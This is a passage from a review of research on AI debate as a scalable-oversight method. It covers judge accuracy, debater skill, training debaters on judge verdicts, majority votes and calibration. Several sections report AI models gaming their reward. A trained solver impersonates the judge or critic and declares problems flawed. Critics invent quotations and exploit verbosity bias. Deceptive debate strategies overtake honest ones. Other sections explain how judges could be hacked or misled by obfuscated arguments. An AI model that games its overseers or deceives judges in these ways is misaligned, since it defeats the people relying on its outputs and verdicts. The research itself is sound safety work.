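Michael and colleagues saw the same contrast when they compared human debaters with GPT-4. Judges were six points more accurate in debates between people than in debates between copies of GPT-4, but in consultancy they were six points less accurate with human advisers than with GPT-4. Each difference could be due to chance, but together they fit the pattern that judges are more accurate with more skilled debaters and less accurate with more skilled advisers.

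GPT-4 debated less well than people. About 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. On a five-point scale, judges gave it 1.6 for answering its opponent's arguments and gave people 2.5. Julian Michael later told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had made the models debate well enough for results to start to appear.

Khan and colleagues also gave human judges debates between weaker models. The debater in their main experiment was rated 141, averaged over the model judges. The weaker models were a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. People judged both sets of debates less accurately than debates between GPT-4 models, where accuracy had ranged from 86% to 92% over several experiments. The questions differed, so harder questions may explain some of the drop.

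Human judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. If the ratings had measured persuasiveness to people, the judges should have been noticeably more accurate with Claude's debates. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. A debater that gets better at persuading model judges may therefore not improve as much at persuading people.

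Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a stronger relationship between debater strength and judge accuracy when they improved the debaters' prompts instead of selecting speeches. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. After each tournament, they discarded the lower-rated half in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. After 20 rounds, the correlation between the prompts' ratings and judge accuracy was 0.892.

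That figure comes from one small model and only ten questions. It also includes an "inept" style, for which the researchers chose the worst prompts. When both debaters argue badly, the judge gets little useful information, so including this style could produce a high correlation even if accuracy hardly varied among the competent debaters. The researchers describe the result as relatively weak evidence that skilled debate brings out the truth.

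Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect on QuALITY and two other question sets with hidden texts. They rated five debaters, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4, and judge accuracy rose modestly with the ratings. Best-of-4 improved Gemini's rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The debates used for the ratings had only opening statements, so a strong debater could not expose an opponent's lie. If skill helps mainly through better rebuttals, this experiment would have missed much of the benefit.

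### When the judge can see everything

On questions without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found little difference between the debaters in their ratings or in the judge's accuracy. Debaters still had an advantage when defending the correct answer, but that advantage did not clearly grow with their rating. The researchers suggest that a judge who can see the whole problem depends less on what the debaters write.

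Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, also found that judges were not more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. They generated 100 wrong answers, each with a proof, to grade-school maths problems. Seven models then debated the right and wrong answers in a single round before four model judges. The judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

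The ratings in this experiment were a poor guide to the debaters' general ability:

| Judge | Highest-rated debater | GPT-4o's place among the seven debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 7th |
| Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Sonnet | 7th |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6th |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5th |

GPT-4o was one of the most capable models in the group, but when it was the judge, it preferred the arguments of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B to its own. Panickssery and colleagues found some evidence that judges favour debaters from related models. More capable debaters may also be worse at defending false proofs. Khan and colleagues had noticed that models struggle to write persuasive proofs of wrong answers and often admit the error. Whatever the cause, a high rating here did not mean that a debater understood the problem better, so there was little reason to expect higher-rated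 debaters to make the judge more accurate.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared debaters by general ability instead of persuasiveness. The researchers treated debate as a game between the judge, who tries to find the correct answer, and the debaters, who can mislead it. They measured ability with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. On TruthfulQA, more capable judges did better, but the debaters' ability did not affect the judge's accuracy.

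The researchers consider this promising because it suggests that a capable judge can cope with debaters much more capable than those tested so far. But more capable debaters did not make the judge more accurate. The pattern was similar on QuALITY, where Khan's results would suggest an improvement. The two findings are compatible if the more capable model is often not the more skilled debater, as in the maths experiment.

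### Do more rounds help?

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds with GPT-4-Turbo debaters. Strong model judges were about as accurate after six rounds as after one or two, even though a longer debate gives a skilled debater more chances to answer its opponent. GPT-3.5-Turbo judges became significantly less accurate after the second round, and the researchers think the model could not reason well about a longer exchange.

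They attribute the lack of improvement to the dishonest debater becoming more persuasive as the debate continues, while the honest one often fails to find the best quotations. But another of their analyses suggests the opposite. When GPT-4-Turbo scored possible speeches for best-of-N selection, its scores for the dishonest debater fell from round to round and its scores for the honest debater rose. However, GPT-4-Turbo read each speech beside the dummy reply, so its scores don't show how well a speech would have done against the opponent's real reply.

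Extra rounds did improve judges' overall accuracy in consultancy, although both honest and dishonest advisers lost influence as the judge asked more questions. In debate, the opponent may already have raised the objections that a judge would otherwise need several rounds of questions to find.

Debate length also mattered little in other experiments with model judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested removing every speech after the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate had helped, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, and none of the benefit was lost. Arcadia Alignment found that letting the proposer answer the critic led to better solutions on programming problems and puzzles but worse ones on formal proofs.

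There is less evidence about human judges. In the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, human accuracy stayed at about 72% when counter-arguments were added, but those judges could search the story themselves. Neither of the later QuALITY teams assigned human judges to debates with different numbers of rounds. Michael's judges decided when to stop, and they probably asked for more rounds on harder questions, so comparing their short and long debates would not show whether another round helps.

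### Why skill might favour the truth

In both QuALITY experiments with human judges, the most common problem in debates the judge got wrong was that the honest debater used evidence poorly. Better debaters should make this mistake less often. Suppose a story contains a line that proves the correct answer, and each draft of a speech has a 20% chance of quoting it. At least one of 16 independent drafts will then quote the line 97% of the time. If the scoring model gives the highest scores to drafts that quote it, best-of-N will nearly always put the line in front of the judge. The dishonest debater can also choose from 16 drafts, but the story should contain no equally strong evidence for the wrong answer.

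The tournament results fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used longer quotations, more of which were verified, while weaker ones repeated themselves and invented text more often. The explanation would also account for the weaker trend when nothing is hidden from the judge. In a maths problem, the judge already has every fact, so there is no hidden line for the debaters to quote.

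Poor use of evidence by debaters contributed to wrong verdicts in about 8% of the debates that Khan's human judges heard, so eliminating it could raise their accuracy from 88% to at most 96%. An honest debater can quote the decisive line and still lose because the judge overlooks it. More skilled debaters might prevent some of these errors by arguing more clearly, but they can't correct a judge's preference for whichever answer comes second.

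Dishonest debaters also improve. For stronger debaters to help judges, models' ability to refute arguments has to keep up with their ability to make them, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Best-of-N doesn't guarantee this, because it also selects misleading arguments if the judge likes them. In one run by Reedi and colleagues, rational strategies led for most of the tournament, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

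Researchers also cannot easily tell how much a good result depends on weak lies. Michael and colleagues warn that their judges may have done well partly because dishonest debaters missed better strategies. Readers can check the story for a line that the honest debater should have quoted. But to find a lie that would have worked, they would have to invent it, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have refuted it.

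Some of the improvement also came from tailoring speeches to one particular judge. When Khan and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4-Base, to select speeches, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate and the link between debater skill and judge accuracy was weaker. In QuALITY, this tailoring happened to help the honest side more, but it could help the dishonest side on a subject where the judge prefers a false explanation.

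### Were the models just poor liars?

The debaters in these experiments were commercial models that their developers had trained partly to be honest. Both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues warn that this training may have weakened the dishonest side. GPT-4 had already seemed bad at lying in Michael's consultancy experiments. If a model argues less well for false answers than it could, measured judge accuracy will be too high at every level of debater skill.

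But open concessions probably didn't create the upward trend. Every debater defended wrong answers as often as right ones, so one that conceded when defending a wrong answer would lose those debates and get a lower rating. Its judge would be very accurate, because the copy defending the wrong answer kept giving up. Concessions would therefore link low ratings with high accuracy, the reverse of what Khan and colleagues found. They recommend improving debaters by their ratings and not by judge accuracy because a debater can raise judge accuracy by conceding.

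A subtler reluctance to lie could still have contributed. If none of a model's 16 drafts contains a convincing lie, selecting the best draft can improve only the honest side, and the truth's advantage will grow. The consultancy results count against this, because the same method improved the defence of wrong answers more than right ones. The models could therefore produce better lies, at least when no opponent could reply.

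To limit the problem, Carro and colleagues told debaters in their 2026 experiment that they could not concede or abandon their statement. That instruction can prevent a model from openly conceding, but it can't ensure that the model argues as well as it is able to. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments with models trained only to be helpful, which should be more willing to defend a wrong answer.

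Even those models would not cover the case Carro and colleagues raised in 2025, in which a debater sincerely believes a wrong answer and may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one. In the QuALITY debates, by contrast, both sides had read the story and could usually tell which answer was correct.

The best evidence that debate can withstand good liars comes from an experiment with human debaters. In Michael's experiment, human advisers who defended a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, but dishonest debaters from the same group won only 16% of their debates.

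## What happens when debaters are trained to win a judge's verdict?

The proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei uses verdicts to train debaters, but most of the experiments described so far only prompted models to debate or picked the best of several speeches. The few teams that have trained debaters report mixed results. On QuALITY, training the debaters made judges slightly more accurate. In mathematics, a trained critic kept another model from learning to fool the judge, but some critics learned to fool the judge themselves.

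### Why training is a harder test than prompting

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. When a judge's verdict provides the score, the model may learn to argue better, or it may learn judge hacking.

Suppose one speech in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge accept wrong answers. A debater using best-of-16 selection would have such a speech to choose from only 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.999^16). But training can make the phrase slightly more common each time it wins, until it appears in nearly every speech. This happens only if the judge's mistake is consistent, because when a judge errs at random, no phrase wins more often than another and the model has nothing to learn from the errors.

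A judge with high average accuracy can still be easy to exploit. According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into simpler claims until they reach one that the judge can check. If a judge is right about 99% of these simple claims and the debate ends on a random one, the judge will be wrong 1% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 200 claims, and the judge's errors are independent, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) that the judge is wrong about at least one of them.

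Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge must be able to handle the worst claim an opponent can reach, and that a majority vote won't remove a bias that jurors share. Hilton and Irving identify the same weakness in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In mathematical models of debate, a person typically judges the claims at the ends of a branching tree, and is assumed not to make too many errors in unknown places. A debater trained against that person may learn where those errors are.

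### Training on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY questions. An earlier attempt at debate training in 2023 had not made judges significantly more accurate.

The model first learned to imitate transcripts from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams. It then debated copies of itself over two rounds. One debater wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns, and the debate continued from both, so every debate branched into four endings. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer across the endings that followed it.

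The researchers used these scores in a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses. The standard method records only which response is better. The variant also takes account of how much better it is, by converting the two scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a target probability that the first speech is preferable:

*P* = *σ*(7 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Here *σ* is the function that converts log-odds into probabilities, as in the detective-story analysis. If the judge is 60% confident after one speech and 50% after the other, the target is 67%. If the figures are 90% and 20%, the target is over 99%, and the model learns a much stronger preference. No step uses the correct answers.

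The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it was overconfident and agreed with an unopposed adviser 72% of the time, even though the adviser was wrong half the time.

Debate training raised the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. Training advisers for consultancy instead led the judge to accept their answers more often (about half the time, up from 36%) but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

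The researchers also tested two kinds of consultancy to find out what the opponent contributed. In both, the judge heard a case for each answer, but neither adviser saw the other's speeches. The table averages accuracy over models from different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
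| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over a single adviser came from the judge hearing both sides. Replies seem to have added little, and the judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply. Either the debaters were poor at refuting each other or the judge ignored their refutations. The experiment therefore supports training with two sides more than it supports the original idea that an opponent exposes lies.

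The trained debaters also argued differently from the trained advisers. Debaters came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while advisers quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in the advisers' second speech repeated ones from their first. As a judge, GPT-4o, which had not been part of the training, favoured nearly the same debaters as the original judge (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed with it much less about the advisers (0.51). The advisers had probably learned some habits that worked only on the judge they trained with.

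One reason may be that both debaters were copies of the same model with the same role, so a trick that worked equally well for right and wrong answers gave neither an advantage. This protection disappears when the debaters have different roles, for example when one proposes an answer and the other attacks it.

### Training a solver with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models in such roles in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the reward. Their model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

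In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour. In debate, a critic commented on the solution before the judge decided, and earned one minus the solver's reward. A single model learned both roles. Nobody assigned the solver a right or wrong answer, but the critic always gained when the judge rejected the solution.

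The researchers kept the answer key out of this training and used it only to measure what was happening. They tracked how often the solver was right and how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. For the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

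*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If the solver then learns to win the judge over, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.20. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 72%, because most answers are still right.

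In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Another solver, trained directly on the answer key, provided an estimate of the best achievable result.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
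| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training continued. Without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that declines after its peak could leave them with a much worse model.

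The baseline solver used crude tricks, such as adding text written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. It also made authoritative-sounding claims and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver did not learn to impersonate the judge or critic, though it still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed.

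Persuading the judge also seems easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the baseline solver lost less of its reward from the judge. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

Part of debate's stability may come from slower learning. To keep training with two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Comparing debate with the baseline after the same number of steps therefore favours debate, because its solver had less opportunity to learn tricks. However, when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, neither improved consistently after about 40% of the run. This is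 some evidence against the explanation, since a solver that was merely slow should have kept finding better ways to win.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions without a critic, the solver exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did not help either. In the best-of-N experiments on programming and puzzles, however, an ordinary critic did help, and improving it added little.

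### When the critic fools the judge

In early tests, the critic's comments grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising comments above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless researchers restrict the players in some way. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

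Even with the limit, the critic stopped following its instructions, which were to confirm correct solutions and put the truth before winning. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned no reward. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also raised trivial ambiguities in the problem, which rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

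The critic became more dishonest when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Still, the judge's MCC held up better with a critic than in the baseline, where the judge mostly repeated the solver's reasoning.

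Letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With this rebuttal, a solver trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge focused more on the mathematics, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, whose performance was already stable.

Kenton and colleagues also told players to mislead the judge. A solver told to give wrong answers soon stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an ordinary solver, both with and without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was the easier way to win. When the critic was also told to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still became about as accurate as it did with an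 ordinary critic.

Training can improve a solver while the judge gets worse at telling right from wrong. A dishonest critic may persuade the judge to reject many correct solutions, but if correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones, training still rewards the solver for being correct. A developer who needs only the solver's answers might accept this, but one who also relies on the verdicts, for example to decide whether an answer is safe to use, could not.

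Another team saw the same split on easier mathematics problems. With a much weaker judge, training through debate made the solver more accurate than training without a critic, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. The team blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment used both rules and had a different result, so the rules can't fully explain what happened.

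The difficulty of the problems may also have mattered. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of the problems it was given before training. A critic has few real errors to report when most solutions are right, so inventing errors may be its only way to win. On harder problems, it can do better by finding real ones.

A critic can also be right but fail to persuade the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic while keeping the solver fixed. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether each solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. The judge's task may have made this worse. The judge had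 to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so a judge that accepted the criticism might still have had to solve the problem.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistake. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might use obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. These arguments are so complex that neither debater can find the flaw.

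In a hypothetical debate, a dishonest debater gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but can't tell which. The honest debater may challenge one step, which the judge then checks. If only one step is wrong, a random guess will find it 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge correctly finds the challenged step sound, and the dishonest debater wins, even without knowing where the flaw is.

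A better judge would be harder to hack, but this argument would still mislead it, because the judge checked the step correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest debater doesn't have to find the faulty step. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance (0.99^100). The same arithmetic would give a long, sound argument a low probability too, so the method's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions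 don't depend on very small changes in these probabilities.

These rules may be hard to use in training. Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long texts. In *When Debate Fails*, they report that the incentives were misaligned even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

A low MCC can mean that the judge ignored a good criticism or that the critic couldn't find the flaw, and an experimenter has to read the criticisms to tell which. The baseline solver's impersonation was plainly judge hacking, since it had nothing to do with the mathematics.

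### Would it work with much more capable debaters?

The forum user gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript* a 90-minute debate on scalable oversight between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his pessimism about AI, and Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal. They spoke at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

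The training experiments give considerable grounds for pessimism about debate. Models found the judge's weaknesses without anyone pointing them out, and the word limit fixed only a weakness that the researchers had noticed. A much more capable debater might find a weakness that lets a single speech leave the judge unable to weigh anything the opponent says afterwards. The opponent could then see the manipulation and still be unable to undo it. Debate relies on manipulation being easier to expose than to carry out, and experiments with today's debaters can't establish that this holds for debaters far more capable than the judge.

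An optimist can answer that the judge doesn't have to be perfect, because training only needs honest answers to win more often than dishonest ones. Kenton and colleagues' solver became more accurate even when it was told to give wrong answers and its critic was deceiving a weakened judge. The critic also removed the solver's worst tricks without the researchers having to identify them first. For the remaining errors, Hilton and Irving suggest ways to make a debate partly robust to systematic human mistakes.

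The disagreement depends partly on whether being right remains the easiest way to win. Being right probably was the easiest way for Kenton and colleagues' solver, which could learn to answer about three-quarters of the problems correctly. When the solver can't solve a problem, it may be able to win only by tricking the judge, and an honest critic may be unable to explain what is wrong.

Mathematics also has clear answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving) argues that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Without an answer key, a developer training a model on such tasks would see the reward rise, as it did in the baseline, but would miss the fall in accuracy.

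## Which changes to the procedure reduce judges' errors?

Human judges' verdicts were more accurate when experimenters discarded low-confidence verdicts or combined several people's verdicts on the same question. Combining verdicts helps less when the judges are models, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Most other changes are untested or have made some judges more accurate and others less accurate.

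| Change | Error it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Discard low-confidence verdicts | Guesses on questions the debate left open | Higher accuracy with people; model judges are overconfident |
| Combine independent verdicts | One judge's lapse | Higher accuracy with people; small gains with models |
| Let judges discuss the debate | A point that only some judges noticed | No clear gain with people; gains and losses with models |
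| Require a minimum number of rounds | Stopping before a debater can reply | No direct test |
| Limit the length of speeches | Verbosity bias | Reduces what a debater gains from length, but not the judge's preference for it |
| Tell the judge to check claims | Trust in unsupported claims | Mixed results, with models only |
| Give the judge a checklist | Missed rebuttals, misread questions | None |

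Before deciding whether to rely on a judge, experimenters can also swap the order of the answers or check that the critic spots errors better than the judge does.

### Do judges know when they are wrong?

Discarding doubtful verdicts works only if judges are right more often when they are confident. Michael and colleagues assessed their judges' calibration with a measure called expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the verdicts by confidence into bins ten percentage points wide, then compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

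ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

In this formula, *n* is the number of verdicts in a bin, *N* is the total number of verdicts, *a* is the share of the bin's verdicts that were right, and *c* is their average confidence. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 75% and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 with an average confidence of 97% and gets 85% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.08. The judge was too cautious in the first bin and too sure in the second, but these errors don't cancel because the formula uses the absolute difference between *a* and *c*.

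Judges had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with human advisers. Some of this gap may be due to chance. In samples this small, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of several hundredths, and the figure would be higher for consultancy because it had fewer sessions. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both, and also when GPT-4 argued.

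A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a judge useful. A judge who knows nothing and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but gives no confident verdicts to keep. GPT-4's debates had the lowest ECE when the researchers counted judges' reported confidence after every round, possibly because many of those reports were between 50% and 60%.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

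In Khan and colleagues' debates, discarding every verdict below 75% confidence raised the accuracy of human judges who read finished transcripts from 88% to 94%, but left only 65% of the verdicts. For every 100 verdicts, this removes about 8 of the 12 wrong ones and about 27 right ones. The human judges in these debates were underconfident, perhaps partly because they could not report more than 95% confidence.

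A confidence threshold would have reduced judges' errors less in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where judges who were at least 95% confident were right only four percentage points more often than average.

In their 2026 experiment on unfamiliar science, Carro and colleagues applied confidence thresholds to the verdicts of people who had read debates. Accuracy rose from 61.3% with no threshold to 74.0% with a threshold of 75 and 75.0% with a threshold of 85, but the threshold of 85 kept just under 28% of the verdicts.

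Discarding low-confidence verdicts works less well with model judges. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts their human judges had seen and found it consistently overconfident. In consultancy, even the few verdicts it was most confident about were not highly accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly always wrong after debates when its instructions contained a false belief, yet it reported an average confidence of 80%. It may have been only playing a role, but a confidence threshold would still have kept most of those wrong answers.

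Questions whose verdicts are discarded still need answers, perhaps from another debate or a more expert judge. If uncertain verdicts carry no penalty in training, a debater who expects to lose could also avoid the penalty by confusing the judge. Even so, an uncertain verdict may be better than a confident mistake. Michael and colleagues hope that judges will at least report being unsure when arguments are too complex to follow.

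### When a majority is worse than one judge

A panel can correct a lapse that a confidence threshold would miss, such as overlooking a rebuttal and feeling certain anyway. If three judges each have a probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

A majority vote of three judges is right when at least two of them are right. If the judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Adding more judges strengthens both effects. With seven judges, the figures are 71.0% and 29.0%.

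Majority voting magnifies a bias that most judges share. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where a common bias favours the wrong answer. A single judge averages 70% and a panel of three averages 76%. But the panel does worse than a single judge on the biased questions, which debaters trained to win would learn to exploit.

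### Combining people's verdicts

Combining several judges' verdicts raised accuracy in Khan and colleagues' final experiment, in which between four and eight people judged each question under each procedure. Every method the researchers tried helped, including taking a simple majority and choosing the answer of the most confident judge. The best methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, which raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

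Three independent judges who are each right 88% of the time would reach 96% by majority vote, and five would reach almost 99%. The human judges' mistakes therefore seem to have been mostly independent. But the experiment had only 47 questions, so the difference between 95% and 98% is little more than one question. The researchers also don't know whose mistakes the voting corrected. It may have made up for inattentive judges, or for honest debaters who argued poorly in some of the debates on a question.

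Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting verdicts they had already collected into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a gain of two groups after the debate.

These figures compare majority votes before and after a debate, not a majority vote and a single judge's decision, so most of the gain comes from the debate. The published counts imply that the same people's individual accuracy rose by 13 points. If it rose from about 45% to 58%, and people's errors were independent, majority voting would produce almost exactly the group figures. Voting would then have added only about four points to the final accuracy, and lowered the starting accuracy by about two points because individuals were right less than half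 the time before the debate.

In half of the groups, most members held a false general belief about the topic. These groups' accuracy rose from 19% to 42%, so their majority was still wrong more often than right.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for how correlated errors limit a panel. For *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

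(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *K*

A panel of *K* judges with a correlation of *ρ* is therefore equivalent to *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. If *ρ* is 0, every judge counts fully, and if it is 1, the whole panel is equivalent to one judge. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above five.

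Panels of models are worth similarly few independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models chose the better of two responses and were together worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families answered questions about what follows from a short text and were worth about 2.2. Neither experiment used debates, where judges may share more or fewer mistakes.

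Choosing models from different developers is not enough to make their errors independent. In the ten-model experiment, shared errors persisted when the researchers varied the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, mixed juries also did worse than independent judges would have.

Shared errors can also mislead experimenters about how strong their evidence is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a test on repeated samples of 100 pairs of responses. The result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when the analysis treated every vote as independent, but in 52% when it treated each pair as one observation. The same problem arises in a debate experiment if several judges read one transcript and the analysis counts each verdict separately.

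Laddha and colleagues tested juries of small models that checked answers against a reference solution. They took the five best judges and tried all ten possible juries of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

Taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts from the same model corrects only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In Khan and colleagues' debates, using three GPT-4-Turbo votes raised accuracy by about four points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, repeated voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit with a small Qwen3 judge comparing finished answers. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Its errors were almost the same each time, with a correlation of at least 0.94.

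### Letting judges discuss the debate

Group discussion didn't improve judges' accuracy in an experiment by Carro and colleagues, though it made them more confident. Unlike in a vote, a judge who noticed a decisive rebuttal could point it out to the others. The 127 participants discussed a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. More verdicts would therefore pass a confidence threshold applied after such a discussion, even though they were no more likely to be right.

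In another condition, 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence rose again.

Discussion did more harm among identical models. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies a true general belief and others a false one. In half of the panels, most members had the true belief, so average accuracy was close to 50% by design. When the panels had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Nearly all of the loss came from panels where most members had started with the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 93% to 82%.

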